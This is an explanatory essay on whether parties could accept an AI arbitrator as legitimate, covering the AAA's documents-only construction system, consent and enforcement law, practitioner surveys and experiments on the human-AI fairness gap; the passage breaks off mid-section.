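# What would make parties accept an AI as a legitimate arbitrator

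## Arbitration, acceptance and procedural justice

Arbitration is a private way of settling a dispute. The parties agree to let someone other than a judge decide it, and the arbitrator considers their evidence and arguments and issues a binding decision, called an award. Courts enforce awards much as they enforce their own judgments. They annul an award (lawyers say "set aside" or "vacate") only on a few grounds, usually a fault in the procedure and seldom because the result was wrong.

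An AI arbitrator is an AI system that produces the decision in an arbitration, with or without a human who reviews and signs it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US organisation that administers arbitrations, now offers one for construction disputes argued on documents alone. Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) keep a human arbitrator in the process. An arbitrator's authority begins with the parties' consent, so it matters what would lead them to accept an AI arbitrator and whether they would be right to.

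In a hypothetical case, a subcontractor on an office building claims $40,000 for extra work that it says the contractor's site manager requested. The contractor denies ordering anything beyond the original contract. Nobody will testify, so the arbitrator must rely on the subcontract, emails, the daily site log, the invoices and a written argument from each side to decide whether the contractor owes the money.

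### From agreement to enforcement

Statutes set the basic rules for such a case, and the parties' contract sets many of the others. Many countries have based their own legislation on the Model Law for international commercial arbitration (UNCITRAL, 2008), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. In the United States, the main statute is the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024).

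Arbitration starts with an agreement between the parties. Under the Model Law, they may put an arbitration clause in their contract before any dispute exists, or make a separate agreement once one has arisen. If one party goes to court anyway and the other requests arbitration in time, the court must send the case to arbitration unless it finds the agreement void, inoperative or impossible to perform. The clause is legally separate from the rest of the contract, so an arbitrator who finds the contract void does not automatically lose the power to decide the dispute. In the invented case, the subcontract contains such a clause. The subcontractor starts the arbitration by filing a demand with the AAA, attaching the clause and paying a fee. The AAA then notifies both sides and sets a deadline for the contractor's answer.

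The parties may agree on any method of choosing an arbitrator. If they have agreed on nothing, the Model Law sets the number at three. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two name the third. The American statute defaults to a single arbitrator, whom a court appoints if the parties have no method or their method fails.

Under the Model Law, anyone approached to serve as an arbitrator must disclose circumstances "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality or independence, and this duty lasts until the proceedings end. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a party with such doubts has fifteen days to challenge the arbitrator in writing. The arbitrators rule on the challenge first. If they reject it, the party can go to court within thirty days, and the court's decision is final. Impartiality means deciding on the merits without favouring either side,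 while independence means having no tie that could influence the decision. An arbitrator who owns shares in one party's company lacks independence, even if they would have decided the case fairly.

Then each side presents its case. The Model Law requires the arbitrator to treat the parties equally and to give each "a full opportunity of presenting his case". Within that limit, the parties can shape the procedure as they wish. Unless they have agreed to do without a hearing, the arbitrator must hold one if either party asks. Each side must receive whatever the other sends to the arbitrator, along with any expert report on which the decision may rest. The fast-track version of the AAA's construction rules covers two-party disputes in which no claim exceeds $150,000, the lawyer Sean Farrell explains. It makes documents-only arbitration the default only up to $25,000, and even there either party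 can ask for a hearing. The dispute between the subcontractor and the contractor involves $40,000, which is above that limit, so they have a decision on paper because both agreed to it.

The arbitrator then writes and signs an award. Under the Model Law, the arbitrator must apply the law the parties chose and the terms of their contract, and may decide by a general sense of fairness only if the parties have expressly authorized it. The award must give reasons unless the parties have waived them. In a small American case, the contractor might learn that it owes $40,000 but little about why. The law firm Preti's *Important Updates to American Arbitration Association Construction Industry Rules and Mediation Procedures* describes awards on the AAA's construction fast track as "generally conclusory" unless the parties request otherwise.

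What the loser can do next is limited. Under the U.S. Code a federal court may vacate an award on four grounds:

- A party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means.
- An arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial.
- The arbitrators misconducted the case, for example by refusing to hear material evidence.
- They exceeded their powers, or failed to produce a definite award.

The Model Law's list is similar. It includes an invalid agreement, a party's inability to present its case, a procedure that departs from what the parties agreed, and conflict with public policy. Neither list includes an ordinary mistake of fact or law. An American court can correct an "evident material miscalculation of figures", so it could fix an error in adding up the invoices, but it has no comparable power when an arbitrator misreads the site log. If the award survives a challenge, or nobody challenges it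 within the three months that both texts allow, the winner can have a court confirm it, and the resulting judgment has the same force as any other.

An arbitrator needs the parties' consent, as a mediator does, but can then make a binding decision that is more final than most trial judges' decisions. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. A judge's power comes from the state and does not depend on the defendant's consent, and a higher court can usually correct the judge's errors of law.

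### Three acts of acceptance

A party can "accept" an arbitrator by agreeing to the arbitrator beforehand, by judging the procedure fair, or by complying after a loss. People do these things at different times and for different reasons. The contractor might sign a standard subcontract without reading the arbitration clause, later decide the procedure was unfair, and still pay because the subcontractor can turn the award into a court judgment. Or it might think the procedure was fair but delay payment because it is short of cash.

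Research on how government regulators deal with organisations gives some reason to distinguish calling a procedure fair from complying with its outcome. *Procedural Justice* (1996) found that satisfaction was more closely associated with ratings of fair procedure than with the regulator's actual decisions. But the only facet of fairness significantly associated with changes in compliance was how much control chief executives felt they had over the process. A regulator is not an arbitrator, and an association does not establish a cause. Still, a survey in which people call an AI arbitrator fair is at best indirect evidence that they would pay when it rules against them.

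The distinction between perceived and warranted legitimacy applies to all three acts. Perceived legitimacy is the parties' belief that the arbitrator is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Warranted legitimacy is what the arbitrator deserves on the facts. Psychologists who study fairness mostly measure beliefs, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) acknowledge in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people may believe a procedure is fair when it is not. An AI arbitrator that warmly thanks both sides for their submissions and then ignores half of the contractor's emails might earn high ratings it does not deserve. It is equally possible for parties to reject a careful and even-handed system merely because it is a machine.

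### Where the idea of procedural justice comes from

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Early psychological research on justice dealt mostly with results, such as who got how much. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996) describes the study of procedures as a second wave and credits its start to a 1975 book by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker.

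Thibaut and Walker classified procedures by who holds process control and who holds decision control. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments on which the decision will rest, and decision control is control over the outcome. In bargaining, the parties keep both. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is common in continental Europe, the tribunal gathers the facts and decides. In an adversarial procedure, the parties investigate and present their cases, and the tribunal decides. Most arbitration, including the invented case, divides control in this adversarial way.

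That split is popular. *Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, describes an earlier experiment in which people compared five ways of resolving a dispute. Participants in every role liked the adversarial procedure best and bargaining least, so they were willing to let a third party decide, provided that they could present their own case. Participants whom the evidence favoured wanted more third-party control than the others did, and those with weak evidence wanted less. A third group, who did not know how strong their evidence would be, preferred procedures that gave both sides access to communication and control. Parties who sign an arbitration clause before any dispute exists are in roughly the third group's position. By the time the award arrives, they are in one of the other two positions, which is one reason why prior agreement may be a poor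 guide to how a loser will feel.

Party control reduces accuracy. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes an experiment by Allan Lind, Thibaut and Walker in which some participants gathered facts as advocates for a client and others as neutral investigators. The advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their own side, while the investigators reported favorable and unfavorable facts in nearly equal proportion. Adversarial procedure had an advantage in another experiment, where the outcomes of similar earlier cases influenced decision-makers in inquisitorial proceedings but not those in adversarial ones.

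In 1978 Thibaut and Walker built a general theory on this tension. They thought that disputes in which everyone gains from the right answer, as in science, should aim at truth and use an inquisitorial procedure. Disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss, including all litigation, should aim at justice and use an adversarial one. Sevier tested the theory on members of the public and found the second half too broad. People saw disputes about who did what as concerned far more with truth than with justice, and they were readier to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the kind of dispute. Thibaut and Walker would call the $40,000 claim a conflict of interest, because money moves from one party to the other. But its central question is factual, whether somebody ordered the work, and Sevier's results suggest that people may care more about a correct answer to that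 than to, say, whether the subcontractor had taken reasonable care.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules of procedural fairness, which *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) defines as follows. Consistency is similar treatment across people and over time. Bias suppression is a procedure's ability to prevent favouritism, and accuracy is its ability to reach high-quality solutions. Correctability means that there are opportunities to fix unfair or mistaken decisions. Representation means that the people affected by a decision take part in making it. Ethicality means that the process meets general standards of fairness and morality.

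Of Leventhal's six rules, only representation overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's scheme, as Tyler points out. Four studies that compared Leventhal's rules found that people put consistency first, while work in Thibaut and Walker's tradition kept finding that representation mattered. The rules can also conflict. For example, a judge who fits each sentence to the offender will give different sentences for the same crime. Arbitration does reasonably well on representation and bias suppression, because parties have the right to present a case and to challenge an arbitrator. It does badly on correctability, because court review is so narrow.

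Much of the appeal of an AI arbitrator is that it could decide cases more consistently and with less bias. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers took over part of judges' work, since they would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigants' race or wealth. He added the condition "unless programmed to be biased", which Chen and colleagues call crucial because an algorithm that learns from past human decisions can also learn their bias.

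The third founding account, which Lind and Tom Tyler set out in a 1988 book, gives more weight to how the decision-maker treats people. According to Sevier's summary of the research, four perceptions shape whether people call a procedure fair: that the decision-maker is neutral, that the decision-maker treats the parties with respect, that the parties have a voice, and that they can trust the decision-maker's motive to be fair. Voice is a party's chance to present its case and have it considered. It may matter both because it can change the result and, as later experiments indicate, because it acknowledges the speaker as someone whose view counts. Neutrality and voice are fairly easy to turn into software requirements. Respect and a motive to be fair are harder, since it is unclear whether an AI system has either, or whether parties would need it to.

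### Five possible grounds for accepting an AI's award

People's existing attitudes towards machines could also change an AI arbitrator's perceived legitimacy without changing its warranted legitimacy. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person.

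Suppose, then, that an AI arbitrator reads the emails and the site log and awards the subcontractor its $40,000. If the contractor accepts the loss as legitimate, it might do so on any of five grounds:

- Agreement: the contractor consented to this arbitrator before the dispute or once it had begun.
- Accuracy: the system decides such cases correctly at least as often as a human arbitrator would.
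- Transparency: the contractor can see how the system arrived at the award and check the steps.
- Voice: the contractor put its side of the story, and the arbitrator took it into account.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the award if something has gone wrong.

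## What parties have agreed to so far, and the view that agreement is enough

In November 2025 the AAA opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Both parties must opt in, and if either declines, a human arbitrator hears the case (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Several arbitral institutions had already published guidelines on AI, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the AAA's launch as the first time a major institution had deployed a tool to generate awards. As of February 2026, the AAA's competitor JAMS offered AI transcription and guidelines for cases that involve AI systems, but nothing comparable to the AI arbitrator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

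### How the system handles a case

Suppose the subcontractor and the contractor both agree to use the system for their $40,000 dispute. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, as of December 2026, describes what would happen. Each side submits a position statement with its claims and arguments, its evidence and the legal authority it relies on. The AI summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check and correct the summaries. For example, if the AI describes an email from the site manager as a request for a price, the subcontractor can object that they read it as an order to start work. The AI then summarizes the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. Both parties can comment on this summary, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

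Gorer (2026) writes in *AI Arbitration* that the AI also proposes a checklist for finding conflicts of interest, which the parties review. After the conflict check, according to the law firm Dechert, the AAA assigns a specially trained arbitrator, who directs the AI's analysis and drafting. The AAA's page lists a panel of 17 arbitrators.

From here on, the parties see nothing until the arbitrator issues the award. The AI summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, such as whether the site manager had authority to order extra work, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator makes any revisions, signs it and issues it. The parties never see the draft or the analysis, so the contractor cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. In an earlier description, the American Arbitration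 Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), the arbitrator became involved only after the AI had drafted the award.

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing. The underlying models come from OpenAI, according to a Verge article excerpted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. The AAA said it would benchmark the draft awards against expert human judgment. A good draft is therefore roughly one that an experienced AAA arbitrator might have written, and the system may have learned any biases in the old awards.

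In return for consent, the AAA mainly offers speed and a lower price. Its page states that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. If a conventional arbitration on documents would cost the subcontractor $8,000, it would save between $2,800 and $3,600, which matters on a $40,000 claim. These numbers need some caution, because the AAA gave nearly the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". They also fit poorly with another AAA projection, which the law firm Akin reports in *International Arbitration* (2026), that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save 40–50% of the time, about twice the gain stated on the AAA's page.

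### How many parties have used it

The AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, four months after its launch, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributed this partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use it, either in advance or after a dispute arises.

Each route has an obstacle. A subcontract from 2024 could not name a service that did not yet exist, and a clause from early 2026 has no effect until a dispute arises. Once the parties are in dispute, their interests diverge. A contractor that expects to lose $40,000 gains from delay, so agreeing to a faster and cheaper procedure would help the other side. It may also be reluctant to agree to anything the subcontractor proposes. This is consistent with LaTour and colleagues' finding that people with weak evidence wanted a third party to have less control.

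The lack of awards is therefore weak evidence that parties distrust machines. It is still some evidence, because if the AAA's projection of 30 to 45 days is right, a case filed in December or January could have finished by March, and apparently none did.

The AAA has since extended the service to commercial disputes. In December 2026, its page cited "early results" for the savings in construction cases but gave no number of cases or awards, so the published figures do not show how many parties have completed the process or how many losing parties have paid.

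A party can also try the system without its opponent's consent. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA, 2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submissions and uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator to produce a non-binding simulated decision. Quinn Emanuel reports that the AAA hopes a low-stakes trial will ease scepticism. It might, although a party that gets a bad result would mainly learn that it should not agree to have the AI arbitrator decide its case.

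### What practitioners say about it

Without a record of cases, surveys are the next best evidence. The largest is the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), which the School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London conducted with the law firm White & Case. It drew on 2,402 questionnaire responses and 117 interviews. Participants included lawyers in private practice, company lawyers, arbitrators, academics and staff of arbitral institutions. The researchers asked whether it is appropriate for arbitrators to use AI for each of several tasks, and told respondents to assume in every case that the arbitrators would oversee the process and review the output.

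| Task | Share who found AI use appropriate |
|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% |
| Summarizing submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Drafting procedural orders and the parts of an award that decide nothing | 60% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Drafting the legal reasoning in an award | 23% |

The AAA's system does both of the tasks at the bottom of the table. Respondents already had human review in mind when they answered, so it is not a reason to discount their opposition. Many thought that parties appoint an arbitrator to do the reasoning, and that an arbitrator who passes it to software is not doing the job. Others doubted that anyone could reliably determine why a language model wrote what it did.

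Still, the question was about what arbitrators may properly do, and it did not specify that both parties had asked for AI. Someone could object strongly to an arbitrator who has a chatbot write the reasons without telling the parties, but have no objection when both parties ask for it. The survey also did not measure what small contractors think, since its respondents work in or around international arbitration. Models have improved a great deal since then, which may have softened opposition based on invented citations and weak legal reasoning, but probably not opposition based on the arbitrator's duty to decide.

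American arbitrators were warier still. In late 2024 Harry Katz and Mark Gough surveyed about 600 members of the National Academy of Arbitrators for one of its study groups, and 219 replied. Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, reports that 87% did not use AI at all in their work as neutrals. The most common first reaction, from 28%, was to reject the idea outright, though 25% expressed some openness to it. Age may account for some of this, as the average member is well over 70. Self-interest may too, because a cheap AI arbitrator would compete with the people answering. When Cameron informally polled 15 arbitrators in Southern California, one gave a more principled reason for writing awards unaided: "The parties have bargained for those reasons, not for AI's."

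A study by the AAA and the legal research company Jus Mundi found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not (AAA, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, 2026). Experience may produce the trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it. And a lawyer who trusts AI to search case law may not want it to decide a client's claim.

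### The argument from party choice

The simplest defence of an AI arbitrator is that parties have sometimes bargained for an AI's reasons, despite the objection by the arbitrator in Cameron's poll that they had not.

The law already lets parties give up a hearing, written reasons and a decision according to law. A court that imposed these terms on an unwilling defendant would cause outrage, but in arbitration the parties agree to them by contract. Those who think agreement is enough see the choice of an AI arbitrator as one more contract term. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically directs courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. Supporters of the AAA's system rely heavily on consent. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2025), published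 in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, describes consent as the system's "cornerstone", and an AAA official told Mayer Brown's audience that "no one can force you to do it".

The parties are also well placed to judge what a decision is worth to them. Suppose a human arbitrator would get disputes like theirs right slightly more often than the AI but would cost each side another $3,000. Two companies with many small disputes could reasonably prefer the cheaper option, and they would bear nearly all the losses from any mistakes. They could have settled by splitting the difference or even tossing a coin, so it would be strange to forbid them to use a system that reads the evidence.

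Another advantage of agreeing before a dispute is that neither company yet knows which side it will be on, so each has a reason to want a procedure that would treat either side decently. Either company can also refuse, so a system with a reputation for favouring contractors would have trouble getting subcontractors to sign.

Those who would forbid parties from choosing an AI arbitrator also have to consider what the parties would do instead. *Faster. Better. Smarter*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), reports that smaller companies and people representing themselves account for nearly 40% of the AAA's commercial and construction cases. Some claimants with small claims will drop them or settle for too little because arbitration costs too much, a problem that Akin says a cheaper service could reduce. *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment*, an essay the AAA published in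 May 2026, leaves open whether AI can decide any kind of arbitral dispute yet, and argues that the only way to find out is to let willing parties try.

All this makes a good case for allowing the service, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the loser should regard the award as legitimate. If the two companies had tossed a coin, the contractor would owe the money because it had promised to pay, but it would not think that anyone had understood the emails. If it later learned that the coin was weighted, the promise would no longer settle whether it had to pay. People who agree to an arbitrator do so on the assumption that the arbitrator will do a particular job, including reading the evidence and favouring neither side.

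The AAA does not seem to think consent is enough either. In a video that Quinn Emanuel quotes, it acknowledges that nobody would trust an AI arbitrator that gave an answer two seconds after someone pressed a button. Two willing parties could still agree to use one. The AAA expects parties to want summaries they can correct and a human who reviews the draft, which suggests that people decide whether to consent partly based on the other grounds for acceptance.

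### Where the law limits the choice

Parties cannot decide by agreement alone what counts as an arbitration, because the winner may need a court to collect the money. Some legal systems require a human arbitrator. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure does so. To enforce an award in another country, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards. Akin warns that a loser could argue that an AI's award was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, or that it violates the public policy of the country where the winner seeks payment.

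American law is unsettled, and Schmitz thinks the parties' agreement might not save an award that no human had signed off on. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with the federal statute, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. That leaves open whether a human decision-maker is one of those attributes or was only assumed when the statute was passed in 1925.

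In the AAA's service, a human arbitrator signs every award. Parties who opt in have therefore accepted a machine's draft on the condition that a person checks it, but they have not shown that they would accept a machine acting alone.

### What the parties know when they agree

Consent counts for more when people understand what they are consenting to, and the AAA's descriptions of its system are not entirely consistent. In its September 2025 announcement, the AAA said that the system would evaluate the merits of claims, and quoted an executive who said that it could "emulate human judgment". On its current page, the AAA calls the system mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool" and says that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but it also says that the AI analyses the key issues and drafts the award. A contractor that reads only the statement about who decides might think it is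 agreeing to a human arbitrator who uses AI for research, and not realize that the software writes the first complete version of the decision.

Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator after a dispute arises can examine the system that will hear it, but those who agree in advance cannot, because software changes. The AAA has already published notes for release 1.6 of its AI arbitrator, and a dispute under a 2026 subcontract might not begin until 2029, when quite different models could be doing the analysis. An ordinary arbitration clause also commits the parties to someone they have not met, but when a dispute arises they usually help choose that person, and they receive disclosures and can challenge the appointment. The AAA could offer something similar by telling parties which version will handle their case and what has changed since they signed, and by letting either one withdraw within a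 fixed period. This would make the agreement somewhat less certain, since a party could use an update as an excuse to back out.

The parties would also need to know how often the system is wrong. The two companies that preferred a cheaper and slightly less accurate arbitrator made a sensible choice only because they knew roughly how much accuracy they were giving up. Without error rates for the AI and the human alternative, parties would know how much money they were saving but not how much accuracy they were losing.

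### Clauses that one side writes

Both parties must agree to the AI arbitrator, but they can do so in advance, and the agreement may be a clause in a form that one of them wrote. The requirement to agree gives little protection to a person who cannot realistically refuse the form. An employee usually gets the arbitration clause with the job offer, and a consumer clicks past it while opening an account. If the clause names an AI arbitrator, both the company and the individual have formally opted in, even though only the company chose the arbitrator.

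The AAA's system currently serves construction and commercial cases, so people do not yet use it this way. But the AAA expects to extend it to areas such as consumer and employment law, Bloomberg Government reports, and lawyers who represent workers already regard employment arbitration as favouring employers. Legal scholars told the outlet that AI adds to worries about bias and inequality. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects that arbitration clauses may come to let parties opt in to or out of AI. That choice would benefit two large companies that each have lawyers, but in a standard employment contract the employer's lawyers would make it.

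Businesses can be in the same position. The invented subcontract is probably the contractor's own form, which it gives to every firm that works on its sites. A small subcontractor can ask for changes, but if it insists, the contractor may hire someone else.

The company that writes the form also tends to arbitrate often, while the other side may do so once. Lawyers call such a company a repeat player. It can learn which arguments work and which arbitrators suit it, and arbitrators may hope that it will appoint them again. Replacing the arbitrator with software would remove the arbitrator's interest in being reappointed, but the organization that sells the service would still need customers.

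However, the advantage of experience could well grow. A contractor with 200 similar disputes could run each one through the Resolution Simulator, notice which ways of describing a change order tend to win, and rewrite its site paperwork to match. It could then fight the cases the simulator predicted it would win and settle the rest. The subcontractor can use the simulator too, but it has only one case to learn from. Consistency makes an AI arbitrator attractive, but it also makes it easier to study than human arbitrators, who differ from one another. Nobody has shown that companies are doing this, and the human arbitrator who reviews each draft might disrupt the pattern. Even so, an AI arbitrator would not necessarily put the two sides on an equal footing just because it has no stake in being reappointed.

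Price can also limit a choice that is formally free. Gorer warns of a two-tier system in which valuable disputes get extended human deliberation and low-value ones go to AI. An employee claiming $6,000 in unpaid wages might have to choose between an AI decision next month and a human one that would cost most of the claim. Nobody has forced them to choose the AI, but their agreement is better evidence of the cost of human arbitration than of their confidence in the AI.

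### Asking again once there is a dispute

Defenders of party choice can reply that the problem is advance clauses, not consent itself. The AAA already accepts agreements that parties make after a dispute arises. An employee who has lost wages has a reason to read about the procedure. They can get advice, see which version of the system would handle the case and compare it with a human arbitrator. If the AAA ignored advance consent in consumer and employment cases and asked both sides again after the dispute arose, that would answer most of the objection to standard forms.

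If both sides must consent again once a dispute exists, one may usually refuse, because one side often gains from delay or expense. A company that could wait out an employee with a small claim would have little reason to agree to a decision in 30 days. The requirement would protect employees who did not want an AI arbitrator, but it would also prevent some who wanted one from using it.

A clause could avoid this by binding only the party that wrote it. The company would promise in advance to accept the AI arbitrator if the employee or customer asked for it after the dispute arose, and would otherwise go to a human arbitrator on the usual terms. Both sides would really consent, the company by drafting the promise and the other side by choosing the AI once there was a dispute and a human was available. The option would still favour claimants who know how to use it, and companies might not offer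 it unless the AAA's rules or a statute required them to. Such clauses would also produce better evidence than the surveys have, because the share of eligible people who chose the AI would reflect decisions made with their own money at stake and a human arbitrator available.

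## How much less fair people rate an AI decision-maker

Most vignette experiments on legal decisions have found a human-AI fairness gap, in which people rate the same procedure as less fair when an AI runs it. These experiments use short invented cases, so researchers don't have to wait for real awards. Participants read a case and rate it, and the researchers randomly vary details such as whether a person or an algorithm decides. Because chance determines who reads which version, a difference in the average ratings probably comes from the detail that changed.

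### The gap in three kinds of case

The first of the two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 2022 included a consumer arbitration. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, with quotas to make the sample resemble the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Everyone read about a man called John Smith, who lost in every story. In the arbitration, John pays an online retailer $2,500 for a camera, finds what he believes is a smudge on the lens and asks for a refund. The retailer refuses, and its terms require arbitration. The arbitrator must decide only whether there is a smudge and whether it discolours John's photos. In another story, a court denies John bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, a court gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

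The researchers also varied three features of the procedure. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable, meaning it followed a flowchart, or based on rigorous reasoning too complex to describe in simple terms. With the flowchart, anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and how different facts would have changed the result. This produced 24 versions, and each participant read one.

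Participants then rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.305. The regression results give these averages for each story:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
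| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks larger where more is at stake, but the differences between the three stories could easily be due to chance. The estimate for arbitration alone is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.70.

The kind of case affected the ratings more than the kind of decision-maker did. Even the human arbitrator scored below the midpoint of the scale, and below the algorithm that decided on bail. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may regard public courts as fairer than private arbitration, although they did not design the experiment to test this. The stories also differ in other ways. In the camera case, the retailer's terms forced John into arbitration, and a reader who believes him about the smudge will think he should have won. He probably gets less sympathy when he has drugs in his car or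 has pleaded guilty to manslaughter. If people do distrust arbitration itself, using a human arbitrator would solve only a small part of the problem. Replacing the algorithm with a human raised the camera case's rating by 0.35 points, but the human arbitrator still scored 1.03 points below the human bail judge.

### How much a hearing and a clear decision can make up

In March 2021 Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, to test whether a hearing or an interpretable decision helps a human more than it helps an algorithm. They needed a large sample to detect such a difference.

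This time the algorithm scored 0.578 points lower than the human. The paper's standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant who had read about a human would give a higher rating than one who had read about an algorithm roughly 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The type of decision-maker and the presence of a hearing together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

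Participants rated the procedure 0.287 points fairer when it included a hearing and 0.295 points fairer when the decision was interpretable, with no significant difference between humans and algorithms in either case. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a similar pattern among 4,250 participants who read about decisions by public authorities. Giving reasons raised the perceived fairness of both humans and machines.

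Together, the hearing and the interpretable decision raised fairness ratings by 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap between the human and the algorithm. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". In a direct comparison, participants also rated an algorithm that offered both features about as fair as a human who offered neither. But a human who offers both is again more than half a point ahead of the algorithm.

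That does little to support replacing a judge in open court, but it is more relevant to the $40,000 dispute between the subcontractor and the contractor. Their human alternative is an arbitrator who decides on documents alone and may give little explanation, which is close to the procedure that the algorithm could match. But the AI would have to offer both a hearing and an interpretable decision to match it, and the AAA's service has no hearing. Parties can correct the AI's summaries, which might give them some of the sense of participation that a hearing gives, but the experiment did not test that. Judging by these numbers, about half the gap would remain if the AI improved only its explanations. A language model's analysis of a construction contract would also be harder to follow than a flowchart.

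When Chen and colleagues checked what participants remembered, about one in five were wrong about whether there had been a hearing, and about one in eight were wrong about the interpretability of the decision. People who did not notice a hearing were unlikely to give credit for it, so the averages may somewhat understate the value of both features.

### Why the algorithm scores lower

People might rate an algorithm as less fair because they expect it to make more mistakes or miss relevant facts. They might also think that it cannot understand John or that he has no real chance to make his case to it. Chen and colleagues asked about all of these beliefs and used a mediation analysis to estimate how much each contributed to the fairness gap.

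Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step. Suppose that replacing the judge with an algorithm makes people expect more wrong decisions, and that this expectation leads them to call the procedure less fair. Expected accuracy is then a mediator. If it explained the whole gap, two people who expected the same accuracy from their decision-maker would give the same fairness rating, even if one had read about a human and the other about an algorithm. In the bail experiment, the four candidates accounted for these shares of the gap:

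- Expected accuracy: 29.3%
- Thoroughness, or considering all the relevant facts: 27.3%
- Understanding John's perspective: 12.0%
- Voice, or John's sense that he could make his arguments: 2.0%

A hearing raised the ratings of both decision-makers, which suggests that people care about being heard. But voice explains very little of the difference between their ratings.

Taken at face value, these results are encouraging for AI arbitration, because developers can measure and improve a system's accuracy and thoroughness, even if humans always have an advantage in empathy. But participants expected the algorithm to be less accurate even though they had just read that it was very accurate, so an institution might not persuade people merely by announcing a low error rate.

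However, the analysis depends on an assumption that Chen and colleagues acknowledge is strong and that they cannot verify. They randomly assigned the decision-maker, but not what people believed about its accuracy. They therefore had to assume that, after they allowed for the type of decision-maker and people's existing characteristics, nothing else affected both those beliefs and the fairness ratings. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but a general dislike of computers could also make someone call the algorithm both inaccurate and unfair without either opinion causing the other.

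The order of the questions adds to the doubt, because participants rated the fairness of the procedure before they estimated its accuracy. Someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have given it a low accuracy score to be consistent, in which case the fairness rating influenced the accuracy estimate rather than the reverse. The percentages are therefore more useful for deciding what researchers should vary next than for predicting what would happen if AI became more accurate.

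### Trust, and willingness to bring a case

People may react differently when they imagine their own case instead of John Smith's. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked 1,822 Americans in two experiments to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Some read that an experienced local judge would resolve the case, and others read that a fully automated AI system would do so, using legislation and earlier decisions.

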